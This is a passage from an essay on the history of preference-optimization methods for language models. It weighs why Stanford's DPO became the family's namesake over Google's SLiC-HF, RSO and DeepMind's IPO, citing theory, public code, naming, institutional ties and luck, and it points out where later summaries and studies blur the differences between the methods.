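The explanation best supported by the documents is DPO's theory. Ng's letter praises the mathematical insight first, and the Google team conceded in print that SLiC lacked theoretical understanding. DPO's derivation also gave other researchers specific parts to change. Azar and colleagues replaced its objective, Ethayarajh and co-authors dropped its model of preferences, and several groups removed its reference model. Each of those papers cites DPO as its starting point. A formula whose settings developers choose by trial would have given them less to build on. The theory explains DPO's dominance of the research literature better than its use in software, because developers don't need the theory to train a chatbot.

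The next explanation is DPO's open code and modest computing needs. In *Life after DPO*, Lambert expected more DPO models than any other kind because DPO was simple and worked with existing training libraries. All three of his teaching documents reprint the same joke picture about it by the computer scientist Tom Goldstein. Yet simplicity doesn't set DPO apart from SLiC-HF, whose calibration loss is just as short and runs on a single network. But DPO's inventors also released working code to the public. torchtune's page for the hinge loss points to Hugging Face's code and not to anything from Google, which suggests that Google had released no version that outsiders adopted.

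The name also helped. "Direct preference optimization" describes what every method in the family does, so it could serve as a label for all of them, whereas "sequence likelihood calibration" describes a technique that a newcomer would have to look up. IPO, CPO, ORPO and SimPO all kept the words "preference optimization". The subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", is even more memorable, though Ng praised the paper without quoting it. A good name isn't enough, however, since the robotics method of An and colleagues has almost the same one and no family of methods was named after it.

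Stanford's reputation is a weak explanation for why DPO got the credit. Merton's Matthew effect predicts that the better-known party will receive it, but Google was at least as well known as Stanford in language models in 2023. Hejna and Sadigh, also at Stanford, published a closely related idea within days of DPO and did not become famous for it, although their work was on robots. Personal connections may have mattered more than the institution. Finn and Christopher Manning were prominent researchers, Ng taught at the same university, and Stanford's course on language processing included a guest lecture on DPO a year after its release. DPO therefore had well-connected readers nearby, though this does not show that anyone favoured a colleague.

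Two of Google's later papers allow a rough comparison, because each had some of DPO's advantages and lacked others.

| Method | Derived from an explicit objective | Tested on dialogue | Can train without a ranking or reward model | Conference paper | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | No | No | Yes, in the direct version | No | Amended form became a setting in the DPO trainer |
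| RSO | Partly, through DPO's formula | Yes | No | Yes | Name attached to the hinge loss in torchtune |
| IPO | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Highly ranked paper, and a setting in the DPO trainer |
| DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Name of the family |

IPO is the most informative case. It came from DeepMind and had a more general theory than DPO, but its paper contained no experiments with language models. It later led the AISTATS ranking, yet most users encounter it as an option in someone else's program. This fits the idea that theory attracts citations while a tested, usable recipe attracts users. RSO also fits this idea, since it had better results than DPO in Google's tests but required users to train a ranking model and generate many answers to every prompt.

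Four cases can't do much to separate at least as many explanations. DPO had the theory, the dialogue test, the public code and the convenient name all at once, so there is no way to test whether it would have received the credit without one of them. The record does provide evidence against two simple explanations: that people compared SLiC-HF with DPO and rejected SLiC-HF, and that the credit went to the more famous institution.

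Luck also played a part, mostly in the autumn of 2023. UltraFeedback and Mistral 7B both came out about four months after DPO, and the first team to combine them with the right learning rate happened to use Stanford's DPO loss. If that team had chosen Google's hinge loss instead, the widely copied software and settings might have been associated with Google. But the team had reasons to choose DPO, which by October already had public code and a derivation that made it look trustworthy. Luck therefore seems to have added to a lead that DPO had already earned.

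### What the name has obscured

Naming a family of methods after its best-known member does no harm if people still know what the other members are, and specialists mostly do. The researchers at Google and DeepMind who put SLiC, DPO and IPO into common frameworks cited the right papers and wrote out the losses, so readers can see that SLiC uses a hinge function and DPO a logistic one.

Shorter accounts can lead readers to credit Stanford with an older idea and miss what it contributed. *Direct Preference Optimization in One Minute*, a summary on a forum for AI safety, describes DPO as essentially raising the likelihood of preferred answers and lowering that of rejected ones. DPO shares that part with SLiC-HF, and with RRHF before it. Such a summary leaves out what was new in May 2023, which was the correction for the reference model and the reason for it.

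Even careful writers also credit the DPO paper with smaller contributions made elsewhere. Lambert's lecture attributes conservative DPO to "the original DPO paper", but Eric Mitchell proposed it in a separate note, partly in response to IPO. Mitchell was an author of both, so the mistake is hardly unfair to him, but it reverses the order of the argument by making the DPO group appear to have dealt with noisy labels before DeepMind raised the problem of overfitting.

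The most serious confusion is that several studies reporting results for "SLiC" tested the version the software provides, which puts the reference model inside the hinge, instead of the original loss. These studies compare two shapes of penalty but leave out the biggest difference between Google's method and Stanford's, which is whether the penalty uses the reference model. The later version of the SimPO paper is an exception, since it tests the original SLiC loss.
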